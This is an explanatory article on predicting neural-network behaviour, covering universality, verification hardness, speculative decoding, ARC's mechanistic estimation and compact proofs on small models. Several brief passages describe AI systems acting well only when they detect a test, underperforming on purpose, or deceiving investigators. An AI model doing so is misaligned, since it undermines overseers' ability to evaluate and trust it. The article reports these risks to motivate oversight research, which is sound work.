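*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proved a result about Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer whose memory is a single line of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the pair in a list of rules, adds the one or two symbols given by the rule to the end of the line, and deletes the first symbol. With 2,027 rules, a Lag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

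The researchers found one set of instructions that made Gemini apply all 2,027 rules correctly with greedy decoding. Each step uses only one rule, so this finite check covers computations of any length. The check assumes that the model responds to each rule the same way every time, and a rounding error that changes a single token could ruin a long computation.

The line of symbols can grow without limit, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The proof therefore relies on a modified form of decoding that ordinary chatbots don't use. The model reads through a window that moves along the line from the beginning, and each new symbol goes at the far end, where the model will read it much later.

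*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeats the proof with 1,857 rules and a Llama 4 model whose weights are public, so others can check it. The paper also proves universality for untrained networks with random weights, using a separately trained codebook to translate the symbols. Since even random networks can be universal, knowing that a trained model is universal gives little help in predicting how it will answer ordinary prompts.

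Undecidability limits what a fully general predictor could do. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a prompted model can simulate any program and its output has no length limit, no method can decide for every starting text whether the model will ever stop or ever write a particular symbol. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares neural networks with Turing machines in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), because people can mostly study either one only through its inputs and outputs.

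Any length limit makes these questions decidable again. If a service cuts off every reply at 10,000 tokens, running the model for up to 10,000 tokens shows whether it stops by itself. The number of prompts up to a given length is also finite, so in principle one could check them all.

Even with the limit, the answers can still take a lot of computation. Wolfram argues that no method can systematically predict a universal system faster than the system runs, because the system could simulate the faster method and would then have to run faster than itself. Zwirn and Delahaye make this precise by showing that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a computation of a million steps, that factor is a few hundred at most. Their bound applies to the steps of the simulated machine, so it still allows the large saving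 from replacing each forward pass with a few lines of code.

### Checking every input is hard

Predicting whether some input leads to a forbidden output is difficult even for a single forward pass. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits makes such a network produce an output within given limits.

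One run of the network can confirm that an input produces a given behaviour. Finding such an input, or showing that none exists, is harder. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90.

The proof of hardness converts logic puzzles into networks. The inputs represent true-or-false statements, and the units combine them so that the output reaches a certain value only if every condition of the puzzle holds. A fast method for checking all ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve all such puzzles and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

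Computer scientists have commonly assumed that these problems take exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the standard form of that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports that independent researchers were then examining the result. Many practical cases were already manageable, and Fortnow says that good tools can often solve or approximate them. He now treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, though textbooks once presented it as a reason to give up. Researchers have also proved properties of some very small models that hold for every input.

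### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some forecasts would fail even with unlimited computing time. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a model will answer "yes" or "no", and the prompt includes the forecast along with an instruction to do the opposite. If the model follows the instruction, either forecast will be wrong, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the model responds to each version of the prompt. Turing's proof uses the same method. It assumes that some program can predict whether any program stops, then constructs a second program that applies the first to its own code and does the opposite of what was predicted.

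Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem, unless the model can compute the forecast itself. If the model had the forecaster's method, it could run it in its chain of thought and then do the opposite of the forecast. This would take enough tokens to finish the calculation, so the model couldn't do it if the forecaster used much more computation than the model had available.

When a model reads a forecast of its own answer, a probability can sometimes be correct even if neither "yes" nor "no" would be. Let p be the forecast probability that the model says "yes". If the model then says "yes" with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If it instead says "yes" whenever p is below 0.5 and "no" otherwise, no forecast it is shown can do better than a coin toss.

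### Many tokens are easy to guess

In Reason's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram says large language models have shown that language is easier to predict than people thought. The models' own output is often easy to predict one token at a time, and many providers use this to speed them up.

Speculative decoding pairs a large model with a small, fast one. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single forward pass. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts drafted tokens until one differs from its own top choice, then replaces that token with its choice. If it accepts the whole draft, the same pass provides one extra token. A version for sampling accepts or replaces drafted tokens at random, using a rule that gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as sampling from the large model alone.

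Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), calculated how many tokens each check yields on average. Let g be the number of drafted tokens and a the chance that the large model accepts each one, and assume that the chances are independent. Every check yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first guess is right, which has probability a, and a third if the first two are right, which has probability a². The total is

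1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per check. A 500-token reply then takes about 150 successive passes through the large model instead of 500.

Acceptance rates in real systems can be higher. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model, which drafts one extra token itself, accepted 85% to 90% of these guesses and generated text 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per check for those rates. EAGLE-3, a drafting method from 2025, made generation up to 6.5 times as fast in its developers' tests.

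Speculative decoding reduces depth but adds work. In the example, the large model processes five positions at each check and keeps 3.4 tokens on average, so it does about 50% more arithmetic than in ordinary decoding. It still finishes sooner, because a GPU serving few users spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can use each fetch for all five positions.

The small model also can't replace the large one. It predicts well because the large model corrects the text every few tokens, so each new draft continues from corrected text. At an acceptance rate of 80%, its chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right without correction is about one in five billion.

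## Estimating the average output of random networks from their weights

Every method described so far runs some network on the prompt in question. Researchers can sometimes estimate a network's average output over many inputs without running it.

The clearest example comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of neural networks from their weights, without running the networks on any inputs. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), not language models. An MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple function such as ReLU to each result, and repeats these steps for several layers. A transformer has a small MLP in each of its layers, but it also has attention, which these networks lack.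 The weights were random, as in a network before training. The average was over inputs made of independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The method estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights. Much of the theory of random networks instead averages over random draws of the weights.

The frequency of a behaviour is also an average. If a checking program scores each harmful reply as 1 and every other reply as 0, the average score is the share of harmful replies. *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which a reply is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the share of catastrophic replies is 10^-18. Finding one by testing random inputs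 would take about 10^18 inputs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million inputs.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The same post describes a network that reads a string of n bits. Its average output should be 0 by a rough argument, but it returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Testing on random inputs would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, or about 8 × 10^-29 for n = 100. This estimate includes the 100 known results but keeps the original guess of 0 for all other inputs, because nothing in the network's structure has shown that they behave like the tested ones.

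If the network does always return 1, this estimate is badly wrong. The centre's researchers accept that. They believe there must be a short explanation for why a network always returns 1, and that the estimator should change its answer only when it has that explanation.

They have no formal definition of "mechanistic". Their working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, the rule does not allow the conclusion that they are correlated in general.

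The rule does allow random choices. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers from June 2026, gives the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. One can start by guessing half, factorise some randomly chosen numbers, and correct the guess only for those numbers, so each result changes the estimate by less than a billionth. Random-input testing would instead use the fraction found in the same sample as the estimate for all the numbers.

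This caution matters in practice because a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Good behaviour on tested inputs may therefore be poor evidence of how the system behaves on untested inputs.

### How cumulant propagation works

Suppose a single ReLU neuron's input is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Half the time the input is negative and the output is 0. The other half of the time the output equals the input, which then averages about 0.80. The mean output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

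Random-input testing can also estimate this number, but slowly. The average squared output is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.40² ≈ 0.34 and the standard deviation is about 0.58. The average output over 100 random inputs typically differs from the true mean by 0.58/√100, or about 0.06, which is 15% of the mean. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 inputs.

In later layers, the inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian. For example, suppose two such neurons have independent inputs, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.83. If it were Gaussian, the mean output would be 0.83 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33. The true value is 0.28, because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, which never happens with a Gaussian.

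In wide networks this error is much smaller. If the neuron combines 256 outputs instead of two, adding half of them and subtracting the other half, the sum is very close to Gaussian and the same shortcut is wrong by only about 0.04%. But neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and small errors add up over the layers. An accurate method has to track both the correlations and the remaining deviations from a Gaussian.

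Wu and colleagues estimate the average output using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances account for, and higher orders do the same for larger groups. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

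The method, cumulant propagation, first chooses a highest order K to track and then works through the network:

1. It describes the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by a table of weights, it calculates the new cumulants exactly. The mean of a weighted sum, for example, is the weighted sum of the means.
3. At each ReLU step, it approximates. It replaces ReLU with a sum of polynomials that fits best where the neuron's input usually falls, drops all but the first few terms, and works out the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs.
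4. After the last layer, it reads off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

Step 3 needs care. For two ReLU neurons whose standard Gaussian inputs have correlation r, the covariance of the outputs is

r/4 + r²/(4π) + r⁴/(48π) + …

In a network 256 neurons wide, a typical correlation between two different neurons is about 0.06, so everything after the second term is negligible. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same two terms give its variance as 0.330 instead of 0.341. This 3% error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such repeated terms separately, and for odd K they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed both corrections, the method's error stopped falling with width.

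The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. The fastest version of the method stores the table of highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces computation by a factor of about the layer's width without changing the answer.

### Speed on wide networks

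A forward pass through a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer. Testing on random inputs needs about 1/ε² passes to reach a typical error of ε, so its total compute grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method can reach the same error with compute that grows as n/ε², which is smaller by a factor of n.

For a random network of width n, tracking means and covariances takes about as much compute as running the network on n random inputs. Ignoring constant factors, averaging the outputs from those n inputs gives a squared error of 1/n, while the covariance method gives 1/n². At a width of 256, these errors are 1/256 and 1/65,536.

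The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, random weights, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and a fairly small target error. It concerns the average error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any single network. It also doesn't show how wide a network must be before the advantage appears.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To measure the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions of their method beat random-input testing across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about a thousandfold with 2 hidden layers, but with 8 it disappeared at the highest order tested, K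 = 4. Testing on inputs spread more evenly than random ones was only 1 to 10 times as efficient as ordinary random-input testing.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than testing. Almost all the method's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computers do very efficiently, but the small remainder of other operations takes most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to solve this, but they have not shown it.

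The method's advantage is larger for rare events. The team had studied rare outputs of language models before turning to random networks, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. To create a rare event in a random network, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

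They compared their method with testing on 5,695 random inputs, which takes a similar amount of arithmetic. When the true probability was about two in a million, the method's typical error was below 30% of that probability. Testing has only a 1% chance of finding even one such event, so it nearly always gives an estimate of zero. When it does find one, its estimate is about 100 times too high. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about two in 100 million.

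### Deep networks and the contest

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. The relative error of random-input testing doesn't depend on depth, so testing would be more accurate in a deep enough network.

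In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to find better methods. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including running the networks. The organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, a contest company that runs the competition with the centre, scores entries by their squared error on the final layer and gives a bonus for using less than the full budget.

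The networks in the contest's first main phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary forward passes. The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of random-input testing. For the second phase, they made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

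A contestant compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) from other contestants' write-ups with the help of a language model. It reports that the error of the centre's third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and 32. It also reports that the fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Several leading entries ran the networks on a fixed set of about 66,000 inputs spread very evenly in all directions. The inputs only need to vary in direction, because doubling an input to these networks doubles the output. This method uses little or no randomness, but it isn't mechanistic, since it assumes that outputs in untested directions are similar to those in nearby tested ones.

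One team also improved on the mechanistic methods by compressing the fourth-order information into at most four patterns per layer. At layer 32, this cut the squared error by 77% compared with the centre's third-order method and by 48% compared with its fourth-order method, while using about 1/200 of the latter's computation. The error was still about eight times the error from using the evenly spread inputs.

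The same team also combined the two approaches. It calculated the average activations at layer 9 mechanistically and compared them with the averages over its test inputs. The difference showed how unrepresentative those inputs were, and using it to correct the estimate for the final layer reduced the squared error by 18%. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up from the second phase, describes a simpler weighted average of a covariance method (75%) and testing (25%), which improved on its baseline by about 25%.

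The best known method for estimating the average output of wide, shallow random networks doesn't require running them, but running the network still works better for deep networks of the size used in the contest's first phase.

### The matching sampling principle

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe that these networks are one case of a much more general principle, which they call the matching sampling principle ("sampling" here means testing on random inputs). They conjecture that, for any network, someone with a suitable explanation of its structure can deduce its average output at least as accurately as random-input testing would estimate it, with about the same amount of computation.

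For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every set of weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² forward passes.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
3. G is mechanistic.

E is an average, Var is a variance, x is the random input, and c is a further input called the context. The left side of the inequality is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the average squared error that testing on random inputs would have with the same number of passes. For example, when ε = 0.1, testing uses 100 passes, and its average squared error is a hundredth of the output's variance.

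The estimator is given an explanation because a network can have an unusual average for a reason that is hard to find. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A quick calculation that treats its parts as independent gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Testing about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect the difference, even if its cause is unknown. A mechanistic estimator needs the cause. Two parts of the circuit might use the same input bits, which makes them correlated. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. Searching for the cause could take far longer than testing 10,000 inputs, so under the principle the estimator receives the explanation in advance.

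This assumes there is always a cause. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the "no-coincidence principle", as Christiano (2026) mentions in *Returning to ARC*. If a simple calculation makes a result look extremely unlikely and it happens anyway, there should be a structural reason. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. If it behaved like a random shuffle, it would leave all eight in place only once in 40,320 times, and for a circuit on ten bits the chance would be far smaller. Anyone who found a large, random-looking circuit that changed nothing would suspect a reason such as its second half undoing its first.

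Christiano argues that mathematics and physics support this belief. People are often surprised by the results of computational experiments, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table, but they almost always find an explanation eventually. This evidence comes from phenomena that people chose to study and could study, so it may not carry over to a network with a trillion weights.

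The principle also has to rule out explanations that just state the answer, such as "the average is 0.49". It does this with the context c, which is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then give the average output for that particular c. In chess, c might be a starting position, and the task might be to estimate how often one program beats another from there. If c has 300 bits, there are about 10^90 possible contexts, and no explanation of the permitted length could list an answer for each, so it has to contain something that helps with contexts nobody has looked at.

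In the random-network results, the weights are the context. There are no trained weights to explain, so θ and π are both empty. They are also empty in the problems studied in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), such as estimating what share of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. These results show that deduction can compete with testing, but they don't show whether an explanation can do what the principle requires.

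Under the principle, a mechanistic estimate only has to match random-input testing, because some averages have no pattern to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random results and there is time to check 512 of them, a mechanistic estimate will be only slightly better than testing. The centre's researchers hope that a method that never does worse than testing will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

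They also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always be slightly more accurate than testing. The squared error of testing after N inputs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. The conjecture required an estimator for which this sum is finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that such estimators exist for several problems, including random logical formulas, but that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The original principle, which requires only that an estimator match testing, is still open.

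### From random weights to trained ones

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated average difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

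Cumulant propagation tracks low-order cumulants and assumes the rest are small, but training can create patterns that appear only in high-order cumulants. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, and the third always equals the product of the other two. Every mean is 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat them as three independent neurons and estimate that all three are +1 one time in eight, when the true figure is one in four.

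A third-order method would catch this. But a trained network might rely on a similar pattern among ten neurons, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10^17 groups of ten. The estimator can't track them all, so it needs some way to identify which groups matter.

The Alignment Research Center post compares the task to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. In another version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double.

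By late 2025, the researchers had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. They did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants are not necessarily the low-order ones. Their explanation instead consists of tables of coefficients that describe the trained function, and they were still looking for an efficient way to add up the resulting terms.

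Building the explanation during training may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. The Alignment Research Center overview argues that if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. But an observer who had watched the training could have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared, before anything hid it.

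Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a model, so the argument doesn't show that the weights of existing models are unreadable. But if the cryptographers are right, it does rule out a method that works on every possible set of weights without further information. The argument also matters for anyone who downloads a finished model, because even developers who publish intermediate versions, as Olmo 3's do, normally save only some of the training steps.

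The estimator may also have to rely on an explanation it can't verify. For example, a training procedure could generate many random networks and keep the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. Someone who observed this would know that the chosen network is unusual, but couldn't give a short proof. The centre's researchers accept unverifiable explanations if the explaining algorithm is accurate on average over training runs. Compensating for this kind of selection could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which they don't think would be practical.

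Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues generated their inputs from a formula, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, as the June overview points out, so someone has to collect examples.

The overview proposes learning about the inputs from examples while still treating the model mechanistically. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has optimised the outside world this way. In the one-neuron case, suppose we know that the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 but don't know their mean, which happens to be 0. We could run the neuron on 100 examples and average the outputs, with a typical error of about 0.058. Or we could use the examples to estimate the mean of the inputs and calculate the average output from that,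 with a typical error of about 0.050. The gain is modest and depends on knowing the shape of the distribution. For real prompts, we would need a good statistical model of human requests, which would probably be another large neural network. The overview says the centre has spent very little time on this problem.

### Criticism and prospects

The overview's author acknowledges the gap between random and trained networks, writing that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a usable explanation, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model the centre's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

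Some readers of Christiano's post doubted that the approach would be useful even if it worked. One argued that a model's computation alone doesn't determine whether it serves people's intentions, because the same reply can be helpful or negligent depending on what the user wanted. The centre's method needs a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and "how often the model acts against its user's wishes" is not one. Random-input testing has the same limit, since a tester also needs some way to recognise a bad reply. The objection doesn't apply to predicting how often a chess program wins or how often a model produces a given word.

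Another reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, since it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Christiano replied that it would never contain a statement that the program was not trying to win. But if the program played badly on purpose in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning from those positions would be lower, and making the estimate would take less computation than playing the games. One could similarly estimate how likely it is that investigating an incident would reveal something terrible. Christiano conceded that a model might also deceive the investigators, and that this problem would need further work.

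Christiano says the programme rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent (the usual training method) can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts the chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Christiano writes that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, so the only way to find out is to run it.

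## Reading the behaviour of very small trained models from their weights

Cumulant propagation works for networks with random weights, and nobody has yet extended it to trained language models. But researchers have found other ways to work out the behaviour of a few very small trained networks from their weights.

### A language model that is a single table

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. This model looks up the current token's vector and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector to get the logits, the scores for the next token. These scores depend only on the current token because the model has no layers to bring in information from earlier ones.

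If the matrix W_E holds all the input vectors and W_U all the output vectors, the whole model is their product:

T = W_U W_E

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T is a table of 2.5 billion logits, one for every pair of tokens. In the row for "Barack", "Obama" probably has a very high logit. We can also use the table to predict behaviour on all possible prompts at once. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit in the current token's row, so every reply must either stop or start repeating itself within 50,000 tokens.

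Filling in the table takes the same arithmetic as running the model once on each of the 50,000 tokens, so working from the weights saves no computation. This model is easy to predict because its output depends only on the last token of the prompt, so there are only 50,000 cases to work out.

The best such a model can do is match how often each token follows each other token in ordinary text. Larger models contain the same product of matrices, because part of each token's vector passes through all the layers unchanged, but other parts of the model also help predict common pairs. *Bigram Subnetworks*, a 2025 paper, found that under 0.2% of a full language model's weights are enough to make these basic predictions, and that most of those weights are in the first layer's small network.

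### What one attention layer adds

Elhage and colleagues then add one layer of attention, without the small networks that normally follow it. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work independently and add their results. Each head gives two more tables with a row and a column for every token. One contains the attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. The other shows how much an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token when the head draws on it.

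Together the two tables describe patterns with a gap in them, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, a head might have a high attention score for the current token "the" and a "read" anywhere earlier in the text, and its other table might show that "read" raises the logit of "book".

Anyone can calculate these tables from the weights, but the tables no longer give the output directly. The model turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, using the same softmax formula that turns logits into probabilities, so each token's share depends on every other token in the text. Suppose "read" has an attention score of 3 and all other tokens have 0. Since e³ is about 20, "read" gets 20/24, or 83%, of the attention in a text of five tokens. In a text of 500 tokens, it gets 20/519, or about 4%. The table entries are the same for both texts, but the boost to "book" is more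 than 20 times smaller in the longer one.

Finding the output for a particular text therefore requires combining the entries for all its tokens, which amounts to a forward pass. Heads in a second layer can also use the output of the first layer's heads, which creates many more routes from input to output. Elhage and colleagues could still explain a good deal about two-layer models of this kind, but they had much less success with the small networks that ordinary transformers also contain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with both attention heads and one of these networks.

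### Proving how often a model is right

When a model has too many possible inputs to list every output in a table, one can still seek a less complete result, such as a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such minimums for 151 small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. Each has one attention layer with a single head, and about 8,300 weights.

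A computer can run each model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. Because this covers every case, it proves each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But each extra number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

A shorter proof has to cover many inputs with one calculation, which requires some knowledge of how the model works. The researchers analysed one of the models by hand and confirmed that the others behaved similarly. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer below it, and raises the logit of whatever number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

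The first shortcut uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average over the numbers in the input. For example, the input 10, 50, 20, 30 is a mixture of simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the model is right on the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixture, so checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. If the proof assumes the worst possible order each time, fewer than 200,000 cases remain.

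This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, but the guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%. The models' actual accuracy is higher, because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't rule out an error.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
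| Find the worst case for parts of the model separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for shared causes | 34.9% | 2 million |

The two proofs in the table that need the least computation find the worst contribution of each part of the model separately and add these up, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. The resulting guarantee can be too low, because the worst cases may never occur together. Suppose two quantities always add up to 10, and each can be as low as 0. Taking the minimum of each separately guarantees only that the sum is at least 0. When two quantities depend on a shared cause, Gross and colleagues' correction moves the part that depends on it from one quantity to the other before taking the minimum. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

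The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but proofs based on a more accurate description of the model gave stronger guarantees for the same length. For example, some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. These proofs gave the strongest guarantees for the models where this pattern was most dominant.

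Testing the model on random inputs would give a closer figure than any of the short proofs, but not with complete certainty. The proof's 95.3% is lower but certain, so it is more useful when even a small chance of a wrong conclusion is unacceptable.

The researchers' main worry about larger models is that small unexplained errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and each matrix is close to a simple pattern plus some noise. The noise mostly cancels out, but nobody had a short argument for why, so a proof has to assume that the errors compound in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was too low to be useful. They suggest aiming for the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment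 Research Center, which funded their project, bases its estimates on the same idea.

### From hand-written proofs to crosscoders

In 2024, Yip and colleagues applied compact proofs to modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Others then applied the method to group operations, which generalise modular addition and include combining rotations or reorderings.

Compact proofs can also be used to compare explanations, by how high a guarantee each one supports with a proof of a given length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how two teams analysed the same group task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of the group networks gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

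That paper, from June 2026, aims to remove the need to write a new proof for each model and task, which is the main practical obstacle. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations in many layers of a model as combinations of a limited number of features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

The procedure goes through the model layer by layer. If the description of one layer is off by at most e, and the next layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, then the description of the next layer is off by at most K × e plus any new error from that layer. This bound can grow quickly. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 after ten layers.

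The researchers tested this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that interact inside a neuron, so the researchers trained a crosscoder to keep such interactions small. In one layer, when they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the new crosscoder retained 63% of the layer's measured contribution, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. This should make later proofs easier, but so far only toy transformers have a useful guarantee for the whole model.

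### Ten weights and an error rate of 1 in 13,000

AlgZoo, the collection of trained networks that Hilton describes, contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights. The Alignment Research Center has spent the most time on a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks process one number at a time and update a few running values, the hidden neurons, after each.

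The smallest model has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller. Hilton gives a hand-built version whose weights are all +1 or −1, which makes the method easy to follow. After the second number, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the logit for the second position is the reverse, −2. The network therefore correctly picks the first position, and the same reasoning works for any two different numbers.

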